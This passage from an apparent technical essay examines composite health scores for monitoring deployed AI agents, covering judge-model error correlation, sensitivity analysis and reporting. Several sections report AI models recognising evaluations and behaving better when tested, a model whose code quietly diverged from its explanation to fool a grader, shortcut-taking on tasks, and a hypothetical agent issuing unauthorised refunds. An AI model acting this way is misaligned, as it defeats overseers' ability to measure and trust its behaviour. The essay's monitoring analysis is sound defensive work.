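Much of what engineers have learned about health indices applies unchanged to AI systems, because it follows from the arithmetic. Complaints and refusals, like temperatures and vibrations, need a common scale. A weighted average can hide a run of unauthorised refunds as easily as a blocked radiator. If over-refusals and complaints both reflect the same fault, the score counts it twice, as it would with two sensors. False alarms also add up over repeated checks in both settings.

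But engineers also make assumptions about the machine and its sensors, and six of these are doubtful for AI systems. Each supports a different step in building a score.

### A temperature and a category

A laboratory can calculate a thermometer's error by measuring the same temperature with a better instrument, because the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. A judge model instead classifies replies as harmful or not, and careful people disagree about the borderline cases.

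People disagree even about questions much simpler than whether something is harmful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used test items on which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They all agreed on some items and split almost evenly between the three answers on others.

Judge models seem to match safety labels less often than other labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of replies and counted how often each model chose the reply that the reference label marked as preferred. On average, the models matched 92% of the labels in a general dataset but only 71% in a dataset about safety. The percentages can't show whether the models are worse at judging safety or the labels reflect a different standard of safety.

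The practical danger for an operator is that the definition of a harmful output may change. Suppose the judge model of the hypothetical customer-service agent gets new instructions at the start of week 2 and counts 12 of that week's replies as harmful, when it would have counted 4 under the old instructions. The sub-score for harmful outputs is then 40 instead of 80, and the composite is 60 instead of 70. The operator can't use a formula to convert the old counts into new ones, as they could to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius.

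The contrast with machines is only partial, because a machine's "health" can't be read directly off an instrument either. Chehade applies degradation models to Alzheimer's patients, using scores on a short test of mental function in place of sensor readings. Some AI signals are also close to physical measurements, such as whether the agent issued a refund above its limit. And an operator who has kept the conversations can have the judge relabel them under the new instructions, but nobody can remeasure an engine's temperature from last year with a better thermometer.

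This assumption therefore matters most when the operator defines the signals. A written definition helps, especially if the operator also measures how often two trained people agree when they apply it. If they agree on only 80% of cases, a small change in the sub-score may come more from how people interpret the definition than from the agent's behavior.

### Errors that judge models share

Degradation models usually treat the error in a sensor reading as random noise that averages to zero. If the errors of several sensors are independent, averaging the readings cancels most of the noise. The readings themselves need not be independent, since a hot engine should raise the reading on every thermometer.

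Judge models often make the same errors. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges (9 / 5.8). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

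Researchers have measured substantial correlations. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, studied more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. The table shows newer results for panels of judges:

| Panel and data | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven developers, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72% |
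| GPT, Claude and Grok, general data (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| The same three, safety data | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Six frontier and five small open-weight models, general data | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |
| The same eleven, safety data | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

If three independent judges are each right 71% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 80% of the time. On the safety data, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

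Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. They also showed how shared errors can mislead someone comparing two systems. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of replies, a test that treated every vote of ten judges as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

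However, some of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels. A wrong label makes every judge that gets the case right appear wrong at the same time. If three judges make independent errors on 3% of cases and 5% of the labels are wrong, each judge appears about 92% accurate and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.59, much like the real figures for GPT, Claude and Grok on the general data.

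Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of label errors. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But this result is for ten open-weight judges that were wrong more than a third of the time, and label errors change the correlation much less for such judges than for accurate ones. The true error correlation between frontier judges could therefore be well below 0.56. An operator can test this by having people recheck the labels that all the judges disagree with.

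Machine sensors can share errors too. If a workshop calibrates ten thermometers against the same faulty reference, all ten will be wrong in the same direction. Investigators of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked several of the aircraft's airspeed probes at about the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and one remedy is to combine different types of instruments.

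That remedy partly works for judge models. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07 on the general data. The mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate there than GPT, Claude and Grok, but it was more accurate on the safety data. Tool-use logs and human labels are probably even better additions, because they differ more from a judge model than another judge model does.

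Shared errors undermine the weighting step. An operator with three sub-scores from three judge models should give them the combined weight of one signal. The margins of error must also account for the shared errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.6, assuming independence makes the standard error 2.4 times too small.

### Failures nobody has listed

CIGRE's procedure for substations begins with a list of the ways the equipment can fail. An operator of an AI system can write such a list, but has less reason to believe it is complete. The scoring sheet for the coffee brand's ordering agent had no category for half the recurring problems people found.

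Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be both harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Another is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

A person can also miss an unlisted failure while looking directly at it. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The solutions looked honest, so the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly from those in its code, enough to change what the solutions did. A monitor that checked only the explanation, or only the code, would have missed the mismatch.

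Lists of machine failure modes also have gaps. According to Chehade, methods that combine several sensors often assume that a machine has only one failure mode, or ignore the effect of having more than one. Chehade's alternative estimates the probability of each failure mode as new readings arrive, and was tested on simulated aircraft engines with two modes. But it is trained on engines whose failure mode is already known, so it cannot identify a mode that isn't listed. An AI agent can also gain new failure modes as soon as its operator connects it to another tool.

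The choice of signals is the step at risk here, because a composite score can't reflect a failure that none of its signals covers. As a safeguard, people can read a random sample of conversations without a checklist. If they read 300 and find nothing new, the operator can be 95% confident that unlisted failures of a kind the readers would recognise occur in fewer than about 1% of conversations. At 10,000 conversations a week, that still allows up to about 100 such failures a week, so reading a sample is useful for finding common unlisted failures but not rare ones.

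### Too few failures to learn from

Engineers could fit the weights of a health index to data from simulated engines that ran until they failed, but many failures of AI systems are never recorded in a usable form. Rao and colleagues collected several reasons: there is no central body to report to, companies have little incentive to report, and each incident database uses its own criteria. The term "AI incident" also lacks a clear definition. Correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist.

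When evidence is scarce, a few events can change an assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That is a reasonable way to use limited evidence, but nobody could fit a formula to so few events.

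A rough rule in medical statistics is to have ten events for each fitted weight. By that rule, fitting the four weights in the customer-service agent's score would require 40 serious failures. At one failure a quarter, collecting them would take ten years.

Alarm thresholds are also a problem, and Gao distinguishes three obstacles. The operator may have too few independent harmless cases to set a threshold with confidence, the scores of harmful and harmless cases may overlap too much for any threshold to work, or live cases may differ from those used for calibration. More calibration data of the same kind reliably helps only with the first.

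Machine monitoring has problems too, however. Owners of expensive equipment usually replace parts before they fail, so few failures are recorded. Chehade also explains that fixed failure thresholds are often unreliable, because the last readings before a failure vary from unit to unit and each failure mode can have its own threshold.

An AI operator can also collect examples of failure more easily than an engineer can with a machine. It can run the real agent thousands of times in a simulated shop, tempt it to break its rules, and keep every violation as a labelled example. These examples show which signals react to a violation, but not how often violations happen with real customers. The agent may also behave differently if it detects the simulation.

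Without a record of real failures, the operator has to set the weights by judgement and can't properly check them against outcomes. Displaying the weights to the nearest percent makes them look more precise than they are.

### A system that keeps being replaced

Wear accumulates, so engineers can forecast it. A common model, described by Chehade, is the Wiener process with positive drift. Its simplest form is

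y(t) = νt + σB(t) + ε(t)

where y(t) is the measured damage at time t, ν is the average wear per unit of time, B(t) is a random walk in continuous time, σ sets the size of its steps, and ε(t) is the measurement error. If the damage is now 40, grows by 2 a week on average and leads to failure at 60, the engineer can expect about ten more weeks. The forecast depends on its being the same machine throughout.

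AI systems rarely stay the same for that long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. An operator who always switched to the newest version would have had about twelve weekly scores for version 5 and ten for version 5.1, far too few to estimate the correlations between signals. Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was difficult to make sure they could monitor a vendor's new features before using them.

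The model is also only one part of the system. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A safety score for one would therefore be little evidence of the other's safety in those areas.

A single wear curve can't describe how updates change an AI model's behaviour, because an update can improve some behaviours and worsen others. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinates much less, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and slightly more likely to discourage or lecture users.

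Machines also change, because mechanics repair them and replace parts. Some of the differences make AI easier to assess. Chehade describes degradation models that give each engine its own wear rate, since no two engines age alike. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a test of one copy applies to all copies with the same settings and tools.

Operators can also replay the same stored requests to an old version and a new one. If the old version gives 4 harmful replies to 10,000 requests and the new one gives 12, a change in customers can't be the cause, although chance still could be. Because outputs vary, it is best to run each request several times.

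Replay has limits in long conversations, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old version wrote. A fair comparison must either use only the next reply or simulate the customer. For an agent, the operator must also restore the tools to their earlier state, since a refund that went through last week is no longer pending. Not every operator has complete logs, and Rao and colleagues report that privacy commitments can prevent companies from sharing the logs they have.

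Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose two checks that an operator can run from outside to detect whether a vendor has changed the model without notice. The first re-estimates the model's ability from 40 prompts and compares the result with earlier estimates. The second compares new replies with stored replies from the model that the vendor claims to provide, which can reveal a switch between two models of equal ability.

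Replacing the model undermines the baselines used for normalisation and any trend that crosses an update. The operator should mark each update on the chart, start a new baseline, and use replay to connect the old scores to the new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Attaching a gauge to an electrical transformer doesn't change how it runs. A language model, however, processes the text that makes up a test, so it can detect signs that the situation isn't real and behave differently.

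In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to measure how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked twelve models up to five yes-or-no questions about each one. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC, the chance that a test transcript scores higher than an ordinary one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, each developer's newest did better than its older ones. The results show how well models can answer when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

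Developers have seen models recognise tests without being prompted to. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while looking for hard-to-find information on the web, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing somebody for a crime. The model had often said it seemed to be in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

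A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a score only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's statements about being in a test had little effect on what it did.

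Newer models may be different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's automated audits, in which a judge model had access to interpretability findings. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that Claude had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

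In a small experiment by peralice, two versions of Claude Fable worked on a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version took fewer shortcuts in both conditions, improving by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. Revealing the test to the model would therefore have doubled the apparent progress. The experiment covers only one task and one very obvious hint, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

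A change in how often a model recognises tests can also create a trend by itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations, recognises a share a of the tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The measured misbehaviour rate is then (1 − a) × p. If a rises from 60% to 80%, the measured rate falls by half while the real behaviour stays the same. In this worst case, the operator would see only an improving score.

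This problem affects signals from live traffic less, because serving real customers isn't a test, but it can still occur. According to some of the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, a system could behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when the risk of detection is low. Training a model on a monitor's score can also improve the score without improving the behaviour. Workshop participants linked such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

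In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the full emissions controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Engineers had written the rule for detecting tests on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code, but a language model can learn in training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

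Measuring in ordinary use is a good remedy for AI too, and tests built from real conversations come close to it. Li and colleagues studied tests made by removing the end of a real conversation and having another model rewrite it. Traces of the original model remained even after nine messages were replaced, and transcripts that began with a Claude model still looked more like ordinary use than those that began with a GPT or Gemini model. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same model family, which an operator can take from its own logs.

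Statistical checks can catch some cases of selective good behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some of the prompts in a safety test. This produces improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. A check for these patterns caught at least 80% of the runs, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The check can miss a model that becomes cautious on every prompt, because its pattern of passes and failures looks normal. Detecting such a model requires an earlier estimate of its ability.

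If an agent recognises that it is being tested, staged tests become less reliable both as inputs to the score and as evidence that the score works. Operators should therefore report staged results separately from live signals and compare the two. If the agent takes no unauthorised actions in 1,000 staged sessions but four in 10,000 live ones, the difference could easily be chance. If it has the same live rate but takes none in 100,000 staged sessions that resemble live use, the staged result probably doesn't reflect how it behaves in live use.

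## Testing a composite score and reporting it

The customer-service agent's composite rose from 67.5 to 70 in the week its unauthorised actions quadrupled. Before acting on a change like that, an operator can run four tests: compare the change with chance variation, repeat the calculation with other defensible choices, plant a known number of incidents, and check old scores against what happened later. The first two need little more than a spreadsheet, and this score fails both.

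### Could chance explain the change?

The agent took one unauthorised action in week 1 and four in week 2. If the underlying rate stayed the same and both weeks had the same number of sessions, each of the five events was equally likely to fall in either week. Of the 32 possible arrangements, five put four events in week 2 and one puts all five there. The chance of four or more events falling in week 2 is therefore 6/32, or about 19%.

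This is a standard test for two counts, which *Federated epidemic surveillance* attributes to Przyborowski and Wilenski and uses to detect surges of disease. The same fourfold rise becomes much harder to put down to chance when the counts are larger:

| Events before | Events after | Chance of such a split if the rate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 8 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 12 | 1.8% |
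| 10 | 40 | About 1 in 84,000 |

If the agent really has become four times as likely to act without permission, three weeks of data on each side of the change would probably show it. An operator who only cares about rises of more than 50% can test for those by setting the chance that an event falls in week 2 to 1.5/2.5 instead of one half. The result is then 34% for one event in week 1 and four in week 2, and about 0.2% for 10 and 40.

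A result of 19% doesn't rule out a real change, because with so few events the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.4 to almost 200. The test also assumes that events are independent. They aren't if one customer found a trick and used it four times, since all four events in week 2 would then come from a single discovery.

The composite needs an error range too. The variance of a count of independent events is roughly equal to the count, so the difference between one and four events has a standard error of √5, or about 2.2 events. Each event takes 5 points off the composite, so this is a standard error of about 11 points. Including the other three signals, and assuming 10,000 harmless requests a week, raises the standard error of the change in the composite to about 12 points. The composite rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% range from about −21 to +26.

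A change fails this test if its range includes zero, and is then best reported as "no clear change". The true range is wider because this calculation leaves out the detectors' own errors.

Weeks without events need the same caution, because a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to three a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that small samples of a model's output can give a false sense of security, and proposes importance sampling. The tester steers the model towards harmful outputs so that they are common enough to count, then corrects for how much less likely the original model was to produce them. This method can measure the risk of a bad answer to a particular request, but the operator still has to find out how often customers make that request.

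### How many weightings agree?

If the other three signals share the remaining weight equally, week 2 scores higher only when unauthorised actions have a weight below 0.28. A more general check is to draw all four weights at random, uniformly from all sets that add up to one, and count how often each week scores higher.

For this example the answer has an exact form. The sub-scores change by +10, −60, +30 and +30, so week 2 scores lower when

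60 × w₂ > 10 × w₁ + 30 × w₃ + 30 × w₄

where w₂ is the weight of unauthorised actions. Drawing four independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then dividing each by their sum, gives uniform random weights. The division doesn't affect the inequality, so the undivided numbers can stand in for the weights. An exponential number exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and averaging this over the other three numbers gives

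60/(60 + 10) × 60/(60 + 30) × 60/(60 + 30) = 6/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/21

Week 2 therefore scores higher in 13/21 of the weight space, or 62%. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) describes this share as the stability of a ranking.

*How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (Baweja, 2026) sets a pass mark of 95% for the share of draws in which the winner stays the same. The study scored seven simulated designs for navigation and timing systems. When an attack disabled satellite signals, one design dominated, and random weights changed the winner in only about 1% of draws. Under normal conditions, when the designs were competitive with one another, the winner changed in 22% of draws. The verdict on the customer-service agent held in 62% of draws, far below the pass mark.

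The 62% also depends on which weights the operator is willing to consider. Uniform draws include many weightings that give almost no weight to unauthorised actions. If the operator requires only that no other signal outweigh unauthorised actions, just one in 363 of the remaining random weightings favours week 2. The equal weights in the example happen to be among the few that do. One modest judgement about priorities, which most operators could make, therefore changes the verdict from uncertain to almost always against week 2.

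### Varying all the choices together

*Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* recalculated the American hospital star ratings under reasonable alternatives and found that decisions other than the weights, including how to standardise the measures, also matter. An operator can't predict from reviews how much these decisions will matter. According to *Composite measures of quality of health care*, some studies found that the method changes hospital rankings substantially, while others found nearly the same rankings whatever the method.

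The OECD handbook recommends two linked analyses. Uncertainty analysis finds out how much the result varies:

1. List the doubtful choices, with the defensible options for each.
2. Give each option a probability.
3. Draw one option for every choice, and compute the composite.
4. Repeat this many times, and look at the spread of the results.

Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of the spread comes from each choice. Its basic measure is again the main effect, but of a choice instead of a signal. The *total effect* also includes the choice's interactions with the other choices.

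A small version of the test for the customer-service agent uses three limits and three weights for unauthorised actions with two formulas, which makes 18 combinations. The table shows whether the composite rises or falls from week 1 to week 2.

| Worst limit | Weight 15% | Weight 25% | Weight 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Arithmetic mean rises, geometric falls | Both fall | Both fall |
| 5 | Both rise | Arithmetic mean rises, geometric falls | Both fall |
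| 10 | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise |

The composite rises in 10 of the 18 combinations. The limit has a main effect of 47.5%, the weight 17.5% and the formula 5%, and interactions make up the remaining 30%. The total effects, which include interactions, are 75% for the limit, 45% for the weight and 22.5% for the formula. If the operator has time to settle only one question, it should be how many unauthorised actions are unacceptable.

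The OECD's own example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, gave different results. The average country moved by almost three places in the ranking. The aggregation method had the largest main effect, at about 25%, followed by leaving out an indicator, at 15%. Normalisation had practically no effect, but that analysis compared standard formulas for rescaling country data, whereas the limits in the table change what counts as unacceptable. The shares depend on the options the analyst includes, so a report should list them along with the results.

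Leaving methods out of a robustness test can make a score look more robust. An audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks 135 countries, tested 47 variants of the index's method. Variants with geometric averages changed the ranking most. The published rank intervals nevertheless use only variants with arithmetic averages, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Even so, China, ranked 42nd, has an interval from 40 to 72. The index explains its decision to leave out geometric averages, which is reasonable for readers who accept that a good result may fully offset a bad one. Readers who reject that should expect wider intervals.

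### Leaving out one signal at a time

A quicker check removes each signal in turn and shares its weight among the others:

| Signal removed | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 70 | +2.5 |
| Harmful outputs | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 63.3 | 86.7 | +23.3 |
| Over-refusals | 70 | 63.3 | −6.7 |
| Complaints | 70 | 63.3 | −6.7 |

A verdict fails this check if it reverses when any single signal is dropped. Here, the finding of improvement fails because dropping either over-refusals or complaints reverses it. It holds only when the dropped signal is the one that got worse.

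Removing a component from the score is a much harder test than changing the weights slightly. *Token Arena* (2026) ranks services that run AI models. Shifting any weight by 10 percentage points never changed the leader and moved no service in the top ten by more than two places, but removing price left only four of the top ten in place. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) found a similar contrast in *AgentPulse*, a score for deployed AI agents. Small changes in the weights had little effect, but dropping the measure of how widely people use each agent raised the score's correlation with a coding benchmark from 0.03 to 0.57, though this comparison covered only 11 agents.

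Builders can also set a pass mark before they see the test results. *CAPE* (2026), a risk score for software vulnerabilities, required a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the original order. Halving either of two particular weights pushed more than a third of the 30 test cases below that mark, so the builders knew to set those two weights with care.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) tested whether every type of input to their model was useful. The model predicts how severe a vulnerability in machine-learning software is from a network of links between vulnerabilities, affected products, discussions and attack techniques. They retrained it seven times, each time without one type of link. The correlation with the standard severity rating, 0.63 for the full model, fell by at least 0.09 each time,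 with a median drop of 0.12, so each type of link contributed something. The 0.63 is less impressive, because the model was trained on a target that includes the standard rating.

An indicator can be worth keeping even if removing it changes nothing. The OECD handbook suggests dropping such indicators to simplify an index, but a count of leaked customer records may stay at zero for years and still be the most important line in the report.

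### Planting known incidents

The tests so far don't check the signals themselves. To check the whole chain, the operator can insert records of known violations into the monitored traffic and trace them through to the composite. Stored or specially written transcripts are better for this than live attempts to tempt the agent, because the agent can't recognise the test and change its behaviour, and no real refund is issued. The operator marks the inserted records so it can remove them from the official figures afterwards.

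The chain from incident to action can break at several points. If the raw count doesn't rise, the detector missed the incidents or isn't connected to the count. If the count rises but the sub-score doesn't fall, the signal was already past its limit and clipping hides the increase. If the sub-score falls but the composite still doesn't reach the level for action, the other signals are offsetting the drop.

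Suppose the operator investigates whenever the composite drops below 50. Planting four unauthorised actions in week 1 brings the total to five and lowers the composite to 47.5, which triggers an investigation. In week 2 the other signals are better, so the composite can't fall below 65 however many unauthorised actions the operator plants. The operator should therefore test the alarm in good weeks as well as mediocre ones, since good results on other signals can stop it from triggering.

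The number of planted incidents limits what the operator can conclude. If the monitor catches all of 20, the operator can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to incidents of that kind is at least 86%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59. Neither result is much evidence about incidents of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

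Someone who compares systems can test the score by including one they know is bad. Baweja included a simple satellite receiver that claimed to use all seven recommended protective techniques. Because the score rewarded claims, the receiver came second of seven under normal conditions, with 0.69, ahead of a more resilient design with 0.34. It then failed under every attack. A buyer could test an index of AI agents the same way, by including an agent with excellent documentation and permissions that nobody enforces.

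### Comparing ratings with what happened

The most convincing test of a composite score is whether low scores precede problems. Engineers seldom run this test, even on machines. McGrail and Heywood (2025), in *Closing the loop on health indices*, describe one case where engineers could. A power transmission company had rated about 800 large transformers and shunt reactors. It replaced 14 of them in one year, and engineers examined the old units as they dismantled them.

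A panel of experts set the ratings by discussing all the available data, not by using a formula. The ratings ran from 1, for units that needed replacement within five years, to 4, for units that should last at least another 15 years. The examination showed that the panel had rated six of the 14 units one category off and one unit two categories off.

That case shows a risk of monitoring by trend. The transformer, which dated from 1965, failed suddenly after the panel had rated it 4. As the paper insulation inside a transformer ages, it releases a chemical called 2-furfural into the oil, and engineers judge the insulation's condition by how much has built up. The owner had changed the oil during a refurbishment in 2005, which removed the 2-furfural, and it can take years to build up again. McGrail and Heywood think that with that evidence the panel could have rated the unit 2b, meaning that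 it might need replacement within ten years.

Operators of AI systems sometimes reset the records behind a score, for example when they move to a new logging system or close old complaints. Counts are then low because the record is short, so the affected sub-scores should read "unknown" until enough new data has come in.

Other errors made transformers look worse than they were. The panel gave one transformer the worst rating mainly because its sister unit had failed, but the two turned out to have different windings. It gave another the worst rating for overheating, but the cause was a faulty joint that engineers might have been able to repair on site if they had had better tests.

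In *Misleading labels*, McGrail (2024) reports a similar check on 30 transformers replaced from a fleet of more than 900. The ratings were right for 20, off by one category for five and by more than one for the other five. Seven of the ten wrong ratings were too pessimistic. Both checks cover only transformers that failed or that the owner chose to replace, so they can't show how many of those still in service are rated too optimistically.

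An AI operator can avoid that gap by auditing a random sample of weeks with good scores as thoroughly as those with bad scores. The outcomes must also be independent of the score. Gao and colleagues removed every signal taken from the software platform GitHub before testing whether their score predicted popularity there. For the customer-service agent, refunds that the accounting department later reverses would be a suitable outcome, as long as the score doesn't count them.

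Because serious AI failures leave few usable records, the comparison will often rest on small numbers. If a year has ten reversed refunds and eight of them follow weeks in the lower-scoring half, chance alone would put eight or more there 5.5% of the time. Once there are enough bad outcomes to tell, the score fails if they are no more common after low scores than after high ones. Foundjem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between their severity score and the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents, which is better evidence for the score than agreement with another rating would be.

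### A form for reporting the score

McGrail and Heywood list five properties of a good index. Two of them match CIGRE's conditions about urgency. The others are that it answers one clearly stated question, that readers can trace which data produced a value, and that there is a sound technical reason for the value. A short form can cover most of this. Here it is for the customer-service agent in week 2:

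| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Track this agent from week to week; unsuitable for alarms or for comparison with other agents |
| Signals | Harmful outputs, unauthorised actions, over-refusals and complaints, each with its source and error rates |
| Omissions | Legal compliance, outages, slight harm spread over many users |
| Limits | Best 0 for all; worst 20 per 10,000 conversations, 5 per 10,000 sessions, 10 per 100 harmless requests and 20 per 1,000 conversations |
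| Weights | 25% each; one unauthorised action counts as much as 40 complaints |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, so good results can fully offset bad ones |
| Composite and error range | 70; change from week 1 +2.5, 95% range −21 to +26; higher than week 1 in 62% of random weightings |
| Worst component | Unauthorised actions: sub-score 20, four events, up from one |
| Version history | Dates of every change to the model, instructions, tools, detectors, limits and weights |

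The form should fit on one page and accompany the score wherever it appears. Barclay and colleagues found that the details of the American hospital star rating were public but scattered over several documents and web pages, which few patients will piece together. The entry for omissions is probably the easiest to neglect, because no regular data come in about what the score leaves out.

### One score or a dashboard

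A dashboard shows the sub-scores side by side without combining them, so it avoids masking and nobody has to defend the weights. For a single agent with four signals, a dashboard is usually the better choice. McGrail suggests asking whether an index would be useful to somebody who owned only one asset. Often it would not, because the owner could look at the asset directly.

The case for a composite gets stronger as the number of systems and signals grows. A company with 300 agents can't study 1,200 sub-scores every week, so it needs a rule for what to look at first. False alarms also add up across signals. With twenty independent signals and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, at least one will look abnormal in 64% of normal weeks. A manager who wants good news can nearly always find a signal that improved, and a formula fixed in advance prevents that kind of picking. *Improving benchmarking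 by using an explicit framework* adds that composites help to hold organisations accountable and encourage improvement of a whole system, but lists simplistic conclusions among their disadvantages.

A single label can also be too coarse to act on. McGrail gives the example of a motorway bridge in Minneapolis that inspectors had classed as "structurally deficient" since 1990. It was due for replacement in 2020 but collapsed in August 2007, killing 13 people. About 75,000 American bridges had the same label by then, and the label, though correct, did not distinguish the bridges that needed urgent work from the rest.

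Baweja makes the sharper objection that a single number is reliable when one option is clearly best, in which case the buyer hardly needs it, but depends on the weights when the options are close. This is persuasive for purchases but applies less to sorting a long queue of agents, where swapping the 40th and 45th does no harm as long as somebody looks at the worst ones soon. A composite is well suited to that task if agents with a dangerous sub-score go to the front regardless of their average.

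### What should trigger action anyway

Some events call for a response whatever the composite is. The operator should write them down in advance, with a named person and a deadline for each:

- one confirmed event of a kind that the operator has declared intolerable, such as a leak of customer records
- any sub-score below its veto limit, here 40
- a rise in a serious signal that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, counted over as many weeks as necessary
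- a signal that goes missing, or drops to zero without explanation
- a planted incident that the monitor fails to catch
- a new model, tool or detector that nobody has compared with the old one

In week 2 the second of these applies, because the sub-score for unauthorised actions is 20. The 19% from the first test is no reason to wait, since it concerns whether the agent's underlying rate has gone up. The agent did take four actions without permission, and someone can read those four sessions in an afternoon.
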